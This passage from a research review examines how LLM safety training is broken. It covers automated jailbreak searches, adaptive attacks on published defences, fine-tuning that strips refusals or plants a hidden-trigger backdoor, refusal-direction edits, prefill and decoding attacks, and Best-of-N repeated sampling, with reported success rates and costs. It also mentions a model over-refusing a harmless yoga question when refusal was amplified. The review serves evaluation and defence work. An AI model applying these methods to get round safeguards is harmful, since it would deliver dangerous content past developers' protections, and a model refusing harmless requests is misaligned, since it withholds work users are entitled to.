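| Discrimination and abuse | 8.0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |
| Physical safety | 6.7% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Misinformation and politics | 5.4% | 7.3% | 9.7% |
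| Medical, legal and financial advice, and manipulation | 5.0% | 5.9% | 10.9% |
| Privacy | 4.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Intellectual property | 3.3% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

In cybersecurity, PAIR did even better than tree search against Opus 4.8, at 18.5%, while no method exceeded 1% against Fable 5. Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5 in child safety but became much easier to persuade. A different attacker model wrote the prompts for Fable 5.1, and a better attacker may partly explain why it was easier to persuade, but would not explain the improvement in child safety. Franco trusts the direction of the changes more than their size. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the difference comes from the attacker, but he has not done so.

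Some of Fable 5's apparent strength comes from not answering. It returned a non-empty reply to 56.1% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among answered tree-search attempts, the success rates were 9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that Fable 5 is not much harder to break by tree search when it replies. But an attacker who gets an empty reply has still failed, so the lower overall rate reflects real protection. The rate among answered attempts is more useful as a warning of what might happen if Anthropic made the model answer more often.

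Most successes came in the first one or two rounds of revision, and the yield of tree search had dropped sharply by the third. The search ran for at most three rounds, so a much longer search or a better attacker might still find more jailbreaks.

Franco concludes that even the best models are "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". "Reliably" seems too strong for an attacker who wants one particular answer, since tree search failed on more than 90% of requests for each model under the new panel. The study also did not test whether any technique worked as a universal jailbreak that someone could use throughout a long project. It better supports the claim that an attacker who doesn't much mind which harmful requests succeed can collect hundreds of answers in days, at least from models without the filters and account monitoring of a commercial product, which Franco did not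 simulate.

### Why fixed attacks make defences look strong

A tester who had run only the fixed transformations would have found Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 almost unbreakable. Such a static test measures an average over a set of attacks A:

static success rate = (1/|A|) × Σ s(a)

where s(a) is the success rate of attack a. An adaptive attacker cares about the largest s(a) among all the attacks within reach, including those that nobody has yet added to A. By blocking every attack in the set, a developer can bring the average down to zero without affecting the best attack outside it.

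Nasr and colleagues add that many developers use known attacks to build their defences and then report good results on similar ones. Public collections of attacks are small, so a defence can overfit to them without generalising. They also consist of attacks that worked on earlier models, and a real attacker has no reason to use only those. When developers do test with an optimisation method, they often run a generic one with a small budget and don't adapt it to the defence.

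The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt to them. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to work: gradient search, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model suggested changes, or human testing. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely fooled the scoring system.

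| Kind of defence | Number tested | Result of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Success above 95% on all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | Success of 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | 4 | Success above 90% on three and 71% on the fourth |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | Success of 76% on one, rising to 95% when the attacker knew its design; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task for the other |

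Attack success rates were often far higher than in the static tests. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, had a reported success rate of 2% on a fixed benchmark, and the evolutionary search raised it to 96%.

Nasr and colleagues studied 12 defences but tested only two of them against jailbreaks. RPO adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt, and an attacker trained by reinforcement learning beat it on 98% of requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Circuit Breakers trains the model on adversarial examples, and the same kind of attacker beat it on 100%. The researchers tested the other ten against prompt injection, though four of these are detectors of a kind that developers also use to block jailbreaks. The two jailbreak results are decisive for RPO and Circuit Breakers, but the argument that most jailbreak defences would do as badly depends on their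 sharing the weaknesses of static testing with the other ten.

The attackers also had advantages that an ordinary user would lack. Nasr and colleagues gave them ample computing power, since they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at any reasonable cost. The study therefore provides no cost estimates like those on FAR.AI's leaderboard. When attacking detectors, the attackers received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which can guide an automated search towards a successful attack. Three of the four detectors were small models trained to recognise known jailbreaks or injected instructions, much simpler than the classifiers that held up for thousands of hours in Anthropic's bounties. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described an automated attack on systems defended by classifiers.

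People still found some jailbreaks that automated search missed. Nasr and colleagues compared their evolutionary search with an online contest of more than 500 participants on a selection of defences and scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the humans, because it counts a case as a human success if any participant found an attack.

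In image recognition, training on a fixed list of attacks failed. Researchers obtained meaningful robustness only when they generated new attacks during training, and the resulting models resisted only the kinds of attack included. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) applies this approach to language models by training an attacker and a defender together. A defender trained this way should depend less on old attacks, but outsiders would still have to test it with attacks that the attacker never learned.

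### Stronger attackers against stronger targets

Most of these searches use a language model as the attacker, so their results depend on how capable that model is. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. The attackers were 22 open models whose refusals they had removed, and the 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attacker tried four methods on 50 HarmBench requests: PAIR, tree search, persuasion and escalation over several turns.

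More capable models were better attackers. Their average success rose almost in a straight line with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. More capable targets were harder to break, and success fell quickly once the target outscored the strongest attacker. To describe the relationship, the researchers defined the capability gap as

δ = logit(a) − logit(t)

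where a and t are the attacker's and target's MMLU-Pro scores as fractions, and logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0 and 1. They then fitted a line for each target and took the median:

logit(ASR) = 1.73δ − 0.79

ASR is the attack success rate, the share of requests for which at least one of up to 25 attempts works. According to this equation, an attacker with the same score as its target succeeds on about 31% of requests. If the attacker scores 62% and the target 80%, the rate falls to about 9%. If they swap scores, it rises to about 68%.

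The choice of attacker model mattered more than the choice of model to judge replies during the search. A better judge helped pick the most promising prompt but hardly changed whether any of the 25 attempts succeeded. Attackers' success also correlated more closely with their scores in psychology, health and philosophy than with those in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion draws on an understanding of people, although the correlation doesn't prove it.

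If the trend continues, each new open model could make existing systems less safe, since attackers can use it against targets whose defences haven't changed. The researchers also forecast that human testers will become less effective once models surpass them. Their forecast treats a human tester as a model with an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, which is crude because people learn from one jailbreak to the next, work for hours on a single target and use automated tools. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute were still jailbreaking GPT-5.6 in 2026.

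Capability is also an imperfect guide to how well a target resists. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their capability scores predicted, probably because of how Meta trained them. The institute's comparison, which covered different models and attacks, also found capability a poor predictor of resistance. Panfilov and colleagues found a strong pattern across most of their targets, but a developer could not safely infer from it that a more capable model needs less protection.

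### What automation adds and misses

Automated search can try far more prompts than a team of people. Franco's campaign made more than 100,000 attempts in days, and OpenAI used a great deal of computing power for its search on GPT-5.6. Software can also put the same requests to every new version of a model, which let Franco see that Fable 5.1 had improved in one category and got worse in others. The comparison would have been cleaner with the same attacker throughout. A developer who wants to track progress should keep an old attacker so that results stay comparable, and add a new one that reflects what real attackers can use.

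Automated methods also find attacks that people would be unlikely to think of, such as the meaningless suffixes of 2023. But Panfilov and colleagues note that multi-turn attacks, request splitting, and past-tense rephrasing all came from people and did not emerge naturally from automated methods, though they worked on many models once discovered.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) builds variety and coverage into the search so that it does not keep returning near-copies of one jailbreak. This helps with known categories of harm, but a search will not cover a category its designers left out, however long it runs. The judge also limits the search, which cannot reward or report a harmful reply that the judge fails to recognise.

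Most automated tests also count a single harmful answer from the target model as a success. They don't check whether an attacker could complete a whole project, which a human tester can do. Experts can also use automated tools themselves, as those who broke Anthropic's two-stage system did.

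## What fine-tuning experiments show about safety training

The testers in the last two sections changed only what a model read. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new data, changes the model itself. It lets testers investigate why a model refuses a request, such as one to explain how to make a poison. The developer may have removed the knowledge or may only have taught the model to withhold it, and the refusal looks the same either way.

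Suppose a tester trains a model on ten examples of compliance, none of them about poisons, and the model then correctly explains how to make a poison. Ten examples on other subjects could not have taught it the chemistry, so it must have known it already. If the model still gives no answer, the tester has learned less, because a better method might still bring out the knowledge. *Position* (2026), a paper on the loose use of the term "machine unlearning", makes a similar distinction. Many techniques called unlearning only make certain outputs less likely, which does not guarantee that the model is indistinguishable from one retrained without the data.

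### Paid services and published weights

Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples, the developer trains and hosts a private copy of the model, and the customer sends prompts to that copy without receiving the weights. The developer can screen the examples, test the finished copy, run classifiers on its answers and close the customer's account.

Other developers publish their models' weights, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), from FAR.AI, points out that access rules and input and output filters cannot constrain someone who runs the model directly. The "safety gap" is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model with them removed. FAR.AI found that, with safeguards removed, larger models had greater dangerous capabilities. At the time, it saw no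 sign in public documents that the leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models without safeguards.

### Ten examples in 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service and fine-tuned a small version of Llama 2 using the weights Meta had published. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories taken from the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that received a 5.

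| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama 2, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| An ordinary dataset | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Another ordinary dataset | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Each model's starting rate varies between datasets because the researchers used different system prompts (standing instructions to the model) with them. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents. The developers had used thousands or millions of examples for safety training, and from this difference Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had changed the models only superficially.

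The ordinary datasets contained everyday instructions and helpful answers. Fine-tuning on them weakened safety much less, but a company could do this by accident while building a customer service assistant. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with that safety training. Safety weakened consistently more for some categories of harmful request, including malware and fraud, than for others.

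The researchers also tested several defences. OpenAI's screening of training data flagged none of the 100 harmful examples, but GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all of them, so better screening was possible. Another set of ten examples, none explicitly harmful, passed every check, including GPT-4's, and raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 0% to 87.3%. Adding 100 examples of safe behaviour to the 100 harmful ones reduced the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the rate before fine-tuning.

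Testing the finished model can also miss harmful behavior. Qi and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests only when the request contained a hidden trigger. It gave the most harmful kind of reply to 63.3% of requests with the trigger and 4.2% of those without it, so an auditor who did not know the trigger would have found little wrong.

GPT-4 was similarly fragile that year. Fine-tuning it on 15 harmful examples or 100 harmless ones was enough to remove its core safeguards, according to FAR.AI's research page, *Red-Teaming & Evaluation*. All these models are now obsolete. By 2025, OpenAI was using newer systems to screen customers' data, as was Amazon, which sold fine-tuning of an Anthropic model.

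### Fine-tuning services in 2025

FAR.AI then tested whether the newer screening worked. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. Their most effective method was to train a model to be unusually susceptible to one jailbreak and then use that jailbreak on it.

The jailbreak-tuning experiments used StrongREJECT, a set of 60 harmful requests, to measure results. A model scores 0 for a refusal or a useless answer and up to 1 for a specific, convincing one. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after training on plain harmful examples, while the best form of jailbreak-tuning brought every model in the main comparison close to 1. Several strong prompt-only jailbreaks scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. A training job on a closed model cost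 $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours.

Murphy and colleagues tested four fine-tuned OpenAI models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to see whether the training had damaged them. Three did about as well as before, and GPT-4.1 mini got worse. Attackers limited to prompts often get worse performance from a model than this, as Cunningham and colleagues' tests on Claude Opus 4 showed.

OpenAI's and Amazon's screening prevented none of this, and Google's service had no screening. Newer models were no safer. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash was more susceptible than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

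StrongREJECT measures whether an answer is direct and detailed but not whether it is correct. Murphy and colleagues say that, since nearly every model scored at the top of the scale, the question becomes how capable the models are at harmful tasks, which the study did not measure. Most of the work also used one dataset of harmful questions and answers. The study tested the strongest models that customers could fine-tune, which are not always a company's strongest. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, was a small model from 2024, and Anthropic already had much more capable ones.

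Murphy and colleagues conclude that releasing any fine-tunable model also means releasing its "evil twin", which is equally capable and willing to do anything. That is a fair description of published weights, but it goes too far for a paid service, where the fine-tuned model still runs on the developer's computers. The study showed that a customer could make such a model, but not that the customer could use it for months on a dangerous project without the developer noticing.

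### Fifteen open models and a single request

In *GRP-Obliteration* (February 2026), Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft cut the training data to a single request. They used a form of reinforcement learning that usually makes models better behaved, but they set it to reward compliance. The request was harmful but fairly mild, with no mention of violence or illegal activity, and they supplied no example answer. They tested 15 open-weight models from six families on five safety benchmarks and six tests of general ability.

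The table shows some results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The first three rows give the share of harmful requests the model complied with, as each benchmark measures it, and the rest give its ability scores.

| Test | Before | After training on one request |
|---|---|---|
| Sorry-Bench | 13% | 93% |
| HarmBench | 0% | 96% |
| StrongREJECT | 0% | 46% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 49% | 55% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79% | 82% |
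| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 69% | 59% |

The training made the model compliant in all 44 of Sorry-Bench's categories, although it was trained on a request from only one. The model kept most of its general ability but became noticeably worse at following precise instructions. Its much lower result on StrongREJECT suggests that many of its answers were less useful than the other safety benchmarks imply.

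An attack can look successful when it has merely broken the model. Russinovich and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of test into one score:

overall score = attack success rate × (ability after / ability before)

An attack that succeeds on 90% of requests but halves the model's ability scores 45%. Training on the single request averaged 79% across all 15 models, compared with 69% for an older technique that edits the weights directly.

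The team also fine-tuned an image generator whose developers had trained it to avoid harmful pictures. Training it on sexual requests raised the share of harmful pictures in that category from 56% to nearly 90%, but had a weaker and less consistent effect on violent and disturbing ones. Russinovich and colleagues think language models already have broad harmful knowledge from pretraining, so removing refusals exposes it, whereas an image generator may never have learned some of the relevant concepts.

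All 15 models were small by current standards, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. In a blog post about the study, Microsoft (2026) says that today's alignment methods reduce harmful outputs in many real products and that it is not calling them ineffective. It advises companies to repeat safety tests, along with the usual tests of ability, whenever they fine-tune a model.

### Why so little training is enough

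Safety training may add a fairly simple mechanism on top of everything else the model has learned, in which case an attacker has little to undo. The best-known evidence comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. As a model reads text, it represents each token internally as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Such a list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers compared the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, and in each of 13 open models they found a direction r that seemed to control refusal. The quantity

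c = r · x

measures how far an activation x points along r. When the researchers kept c at zero, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they raised it, the models refused harmless ones. One declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because the information could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues could also make the change permanent by editing the weights, for less than $5 of computing on a model with 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each of five families, the edit changed the MMLU score by no more than 1.4 percentage points and lowered the score on TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions and conspiracy theories, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. In some models, the attack's success depended heavily on the system prompt. The edited smallest Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with Meta's standard system prompt and 79.9% without it. The higher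 figure is the relevant one for an open model, because anyone who holds the weights can leave the system prompt out.

The same mechanism may explain some jailbreaks that use prompts alone. In a small Qwen model, a nonsense suffix of the kind Zou and colleagues discovered also suppressed the refusal direction, though the researchers tested only one suffix on one model. Another explanation for why refusals are fragile is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

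Later work suggests that a single direction doesn't fully explain refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found distinct directions for different kinds, such as refusals for safety and refusals of unclear requests. Strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect on behaviour, but removing them left other components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises two other corrections. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that families of directions can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing, and found that a model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

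A result from Russinovich and colleagues seems to conflict with this. After training on the single request, a Gemma model gave 100 harmful requests an average harmfulness rating of 5.96 out of 9, down from 7.97. But both findings could be right, because Zhao and colleagues studied jailbreaks that leave the weights unchanged. The training may also have changed how the model answers when asked for a rating, without changing what it recognises as harmful.

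The edits still work on the models tested, so these corrections don't show that refusals are robust. They do make it less certain why the edits work and whether they would work as well on other models. Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for larger models or for the best proprietary ones.

### Training models to resist retraining

If fine-tuning removes ordinary refusals so easily, a developer can try to build safeguards that survive it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR, which rehearses the attack during safety training. At each step, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data. The developer then adjusts the original weights θ to reduce

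L(a(θ))

where a(θ) is the model after the attack and L is a measure of how unsafe it has become. Ordinary safety training reduces L(θ) instead, so it makes the model safe as released without regard to what happens afterwards. The paper reported that TAR's safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning and called it the first method to hold up under the red-teaming the researchers had done.

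Such results depend on which attacks the researchers rehearse and which they test. *Representation Noising* (2024) reports in an appendix that a stronger attack defeated the rival defence it describes. Whether that defence withstood some other attacks depended on the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the chance elements of training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined defences of this kind, warned against relying on them in their current state, and advised developers to limit their claims to precisely defined attackers. Nasr and colleagues later drew the same lesson about defences against prompts, but it matters more here because an attacker with the weights can try as many variations as he likes without anyone noticing.

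Later researchers found that attackers may not need fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, argue that these defences rest on the mistaken assumption that an attacker must teach the model new harmful behaviour. A pretrained model already holds much harmful knowledge, so an attacker may only need to extract it. Simpler, well-known attacks raised success rates on the protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes the same objection, noting that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with fewer resources than retraining requires.

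*TamperBench* (2026) is a set of tests for comparing defences under the same attacks. It includes seven defences, among them a version of TAR. Another, SDD, trains a model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that an attacker who later trains it on harmful data also damages its general ability. In a check of a third defence, Booster, an attack on a small Llama 2 model scored 0.18 on StrongREJECT without the defence and 0.03 with it. This confirms that Booster has some effect, but the attack was weak even against the unprotected model.

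### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Qi and colleagues suggested stricter selection of pretraining data in 2023, but warned that it could not prevent every jailbreak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested the idea by removing text related to biological threats from the data and training models from scratch on the rest. These models withstood far more harmful fine-tuning than models protected by earlier methods, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. One would expect this resistance if the models lacked the knowledge, since an attacker would have to obtain it and then teach it to them.

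The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so an attacker who has the right documents, or gives the model a search engine, can recover some of what the filter took out. Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. A developer can identify papers about dangerous viruses and leave them out, but the skills needed for a cyberattack overlap with ordinary programming, and few developers would give up a model's ability to program. Filtering also has to happen before the most expensive stage of training, so it can't be applied to models that already exist.

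### Worst-case fine-tuning before release

When OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it assumed that someone would remove the safeguards and asked how much harm the models could then do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the models as dangerous as they could. They trained them for biological tasks with a web browser, and for cybersecurity on contests in which players break into practice systems.

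The resulting models performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below "High", the capability level at which the company requires stronger safeguards. Gpt-oss might add slightly to what an attacker could already do in biology with other open-weight models, but Wallace and colleagues judged that the advance was not substantial. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open model scored about as well as the larger gpt-oss model on most of the biology tests. An internal advisory group reviewed the work and agreed that even OpenAI's own training methods had not brought the larger model to High. The results contributed to the decision to release it.

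The Microsoft study of 2026 removed the smaller model's refusals, but that did not overturn this conclusion, because OpenAI had already assumed that attackers could do so and had based its case for release on what the model could do afterwards. For someone deciding whether to publish weights, testing what a model can do without its refusals is much more useful than measuring how often it refuses.

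The test's reliability still depends on the quality of the training and measurements. OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than most attackers, but its researchers worked for a limited time with the tools of 2025, while people can keep improving downloaded weights for years. OpenAI also ran the test and made the release decision itself. The comparison with other open models can also miss a large total increase in danger, because each release can pass if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

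### Open models, and closed ones without training access

The evidence supports planning as if a model with published weights had no refusals. Refusals may deter casual users and they help companies that build ordinary products, but a determined attacker can remove them cheaply and keep most of the model's ability. The remaining risk depends mainly on what the model can do without refusals and what other tools the attacker already has. A fine-tuning study that reports only a success rate measures neither. A developer who filtered the training data has a better argument that the remaining risk is low, but only for the filtered subjects and for attackers who can't supply the missing information.

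A high success rate in these fine-tuning experiments is poor evidence that someone could easily jailbreak a closed model that outsiders cannot fine-tune. An attacker who can only send prompts cannot edit the weights, and must also get past any classifiers and account reviews. Murphy and colleagues found that jailbreaks that worked better as prompts also tended to work better in fine-tuning, but they had few data points and caution against relying on them.

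The fine-tuning experiments make it likely that a closed model trained by similar methods still has the harmful knowledge it refuses to share, so someone with a good jailbreak or a stolen copy of the weights could obtain it. Open models without refusals can also help attackers find such a jailbreak, as they did in the automated searches by Franco and by Panfilov and colleagues.

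## Experiments on decoding, prefilled answers and repeated sampling

A tester can also change how a model produces an answer without changing its weights. Researchers have adjusted the settings that control word choice, written the first words of the answer themselves, and tried the same request thousands of times. Their results show that a model that refuses a request once may still comply with it under other settings, with a prefilled answer, or on another attempt.

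### From probabilities to words

At each step of an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the decoding procedure picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Many systems instead draw a token at random, after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature:

p_T(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T)

Here p(i) is the model's own probability for token i, and the sum runs over all tokens. A temperature T of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a higher one evens them out, and a lower one raises the probability of the most likely token. Suppose a model that receives a harmful request gives a 95% chance to a token that begins a refusal and 5% to one that begins an answer. At a temperature of 2, the chance of the second token rises to 19%, and at 0.5 it falls to 0.3%. The system may also drop unlikely tokens before sampling,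 for instance by keeping only the most likely tokens that together cover 90% of the probability. In this example, that would remove the token that begins an answer.

A refusal is therefore one sample from a distribution that may still contain a harmful answer. With greedy decoding, the model in the example would refuse every time, but at temperature 1 it would start to comply once in 20 attempts.

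Huang, Gupta and colleagues turned this into an attack on open models in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023). They left the request unchanged and sampled answers under many combinations of temperature and truncation. Qi, Panda and colleagues repeated the attack on the smallest Llama 2 chat model in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). It succeeded on 54.9% of the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 fine-tuning experiments and on 84.3% of a set that Huang and colleagues had used. Both rates come from sampling many answers per request, so they are not comparable with the success rate of an attack that samples only one.

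### Safety training in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues wanted to know why such a simple change worked. The Llama 2 chat model began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests with one of two stock phrases of refusal or apology. The researchers suspected that safety training had taught the model little more than to produce these openings.

To check, they collected harmful answers to all 330 requests from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fed each answer, token by token, to an aligned model and to the base model from which the developer had made it, using a Llama 2 pair and a Gemma pair. At each position, they measured how far the two models' predictions for the next token differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

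D = Σ P_aligned(v) · log[P_aligned(v) / P_base(v)]

The sum runs over every possible next token v, and D is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. D was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would have. D reflects everything the developer did after pretraining, including training the model to chat, so it can't isolate the effect of safety training.

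The researchers also tried the reverse, starting the base models' answers with the first words of a refusal. The Llama 2 base model's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and the Gemma base model's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. These models had no safety training, but they had learned from their training text how a refusal usually continues.

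The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(first token | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token)

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by reducing the probability of a harmful opening, even if the probability that the model continues after such an opening stays high. If these probabilities are 0.001 and 0.9, the harmful answer has a probability of 0.0009. The usual training doesn't correct the second probability. People who write example answers don't start to explain a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that already refuses from the start almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has almost no chance to penalize what would follow one.

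In a prefill attack, the tester writes the opening of the model's answer and lets the model continue. This replaces the first factor with 1, so the probability in the example rises to 0.9. Qi and colleagues found that the Llama 2 chat model's harmful response rate was near zero without a prefill, 42.1% with five prefilled tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% with 40. The same weakness helps explain the optimised suffixes of 2023, which were selected to make a compliant opening more likely. It also helps explain why fine-tuning on harmful examples works so quickly. Six training steps raised the model's harmful rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were in the first tokens.

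To remedy this, the researchers trained the model on 256 deliberately unnatural examples. In half of the cases drawn during training, the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful content and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model helpful. The table shows the share of requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Attack on the Llama 2 chat model | Before | After |
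|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied decoding, the 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied decoding, Huang and colleagues' requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model lost little of its usefulness, beating an older OpenAI model in 49.5% of comparisons, down from 51.8%. The improvement against decoding attacks is good evidence for the explanation, because the training examples did not involve unusual decoding settings. The result against prefilling is less secure, since it comes from a static test that reused existing harmful answers. Harmful fine-tuning could still break the repaired model. A separate method, which limits how far fine-tuning can shift the first five tokens, cut the success rate of one such attack on Llama 2 from 88.9% to 4.6%. This method can protect a paid fine-tuning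 service but not a model whose weights are published.

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried more than 20 strategies and found that prefilling was still consistently effective against all the major open-weight models of the time. Some large reasoning models resisted generic openings, but openings tailored to the particular model worked.

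Other researchers have tried to make refusals last further into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activations still carry a clear signal of harm deep in a harmful answer when researchers insert the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn. The signal grows clearer as the answer gets longer, and a developer could use it to stop the answer partway. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the training instead. Averaged over three models, its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0 between positions 20 and 100, and the models resisted prefilling better.

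### Asking again

An attacker who can't change the settings or the opening can still ask again. If each independent attempt has a chance p of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, 100 attempts give a 9.5% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 give a 63.2% chance. The attacker would need about 4,600 attempts to reach 99%.

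The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If a system always returns the same reply to the same request, 1,000 repetitions amount to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the variation has to come either from how the attacker writes the request or from randomness in the target or its defences. It recommends checking for variation by dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00, so almost every attempt drew a different reply.

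In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) varied each request by making small random changes to its appearance while keeping it readable. The method needs only black-box access and does not use failed attempts to guide later ones. They made up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain text, to 41% within 100 altered attempts and to 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 89% within 10,000 attempts. A run of 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost $9 and produced harmful answers to about half the requests. The researchers checked every apparent success by hand, but they counted answers with relevant information as successes even when the information was incomplete.

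Altering the requests affected success much more than changing the temperature did. After 500 attempts, altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as repeated, unchanged requests on the three text models compared. Setting the temperature to 0 lowered the final success rate on text by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

However, the jailbreaks were unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful text prompt again at a temperature of 1, it produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time. They found no pattern linking particular alterations to particular requests. Best-of-N is therefore a poor substitute for a universal jailbreak, because the attacker would have to repeat the search for every question.

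### The power law and its limits

Across most of the models, Hughes and colleagues found that the average success rate followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = a·N^(−b)

ASR is the share of requests jailbroken within N attempts, a sets the starting level, and b sets how quickly the success rate rises with more attempts. If b is 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves −log(ASR). Three such increases would raise a success rate of 25% to 50%, then 71%, then 84%.

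This is much slower than the repetition formula predicts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference using the same data. They found that the formula holds for each request separately, but that p varies greatly from one request to another. Attempts on the easy requests succeed early, and the average then depends on the hard ones. In the invented example below, half the requests have a 5% chance of success per attempt and half have a 0.01% chance.

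| Attempts per request | Easy requests broken | Hard requests broken | Average | If every request had the average chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.01% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 50% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 55% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

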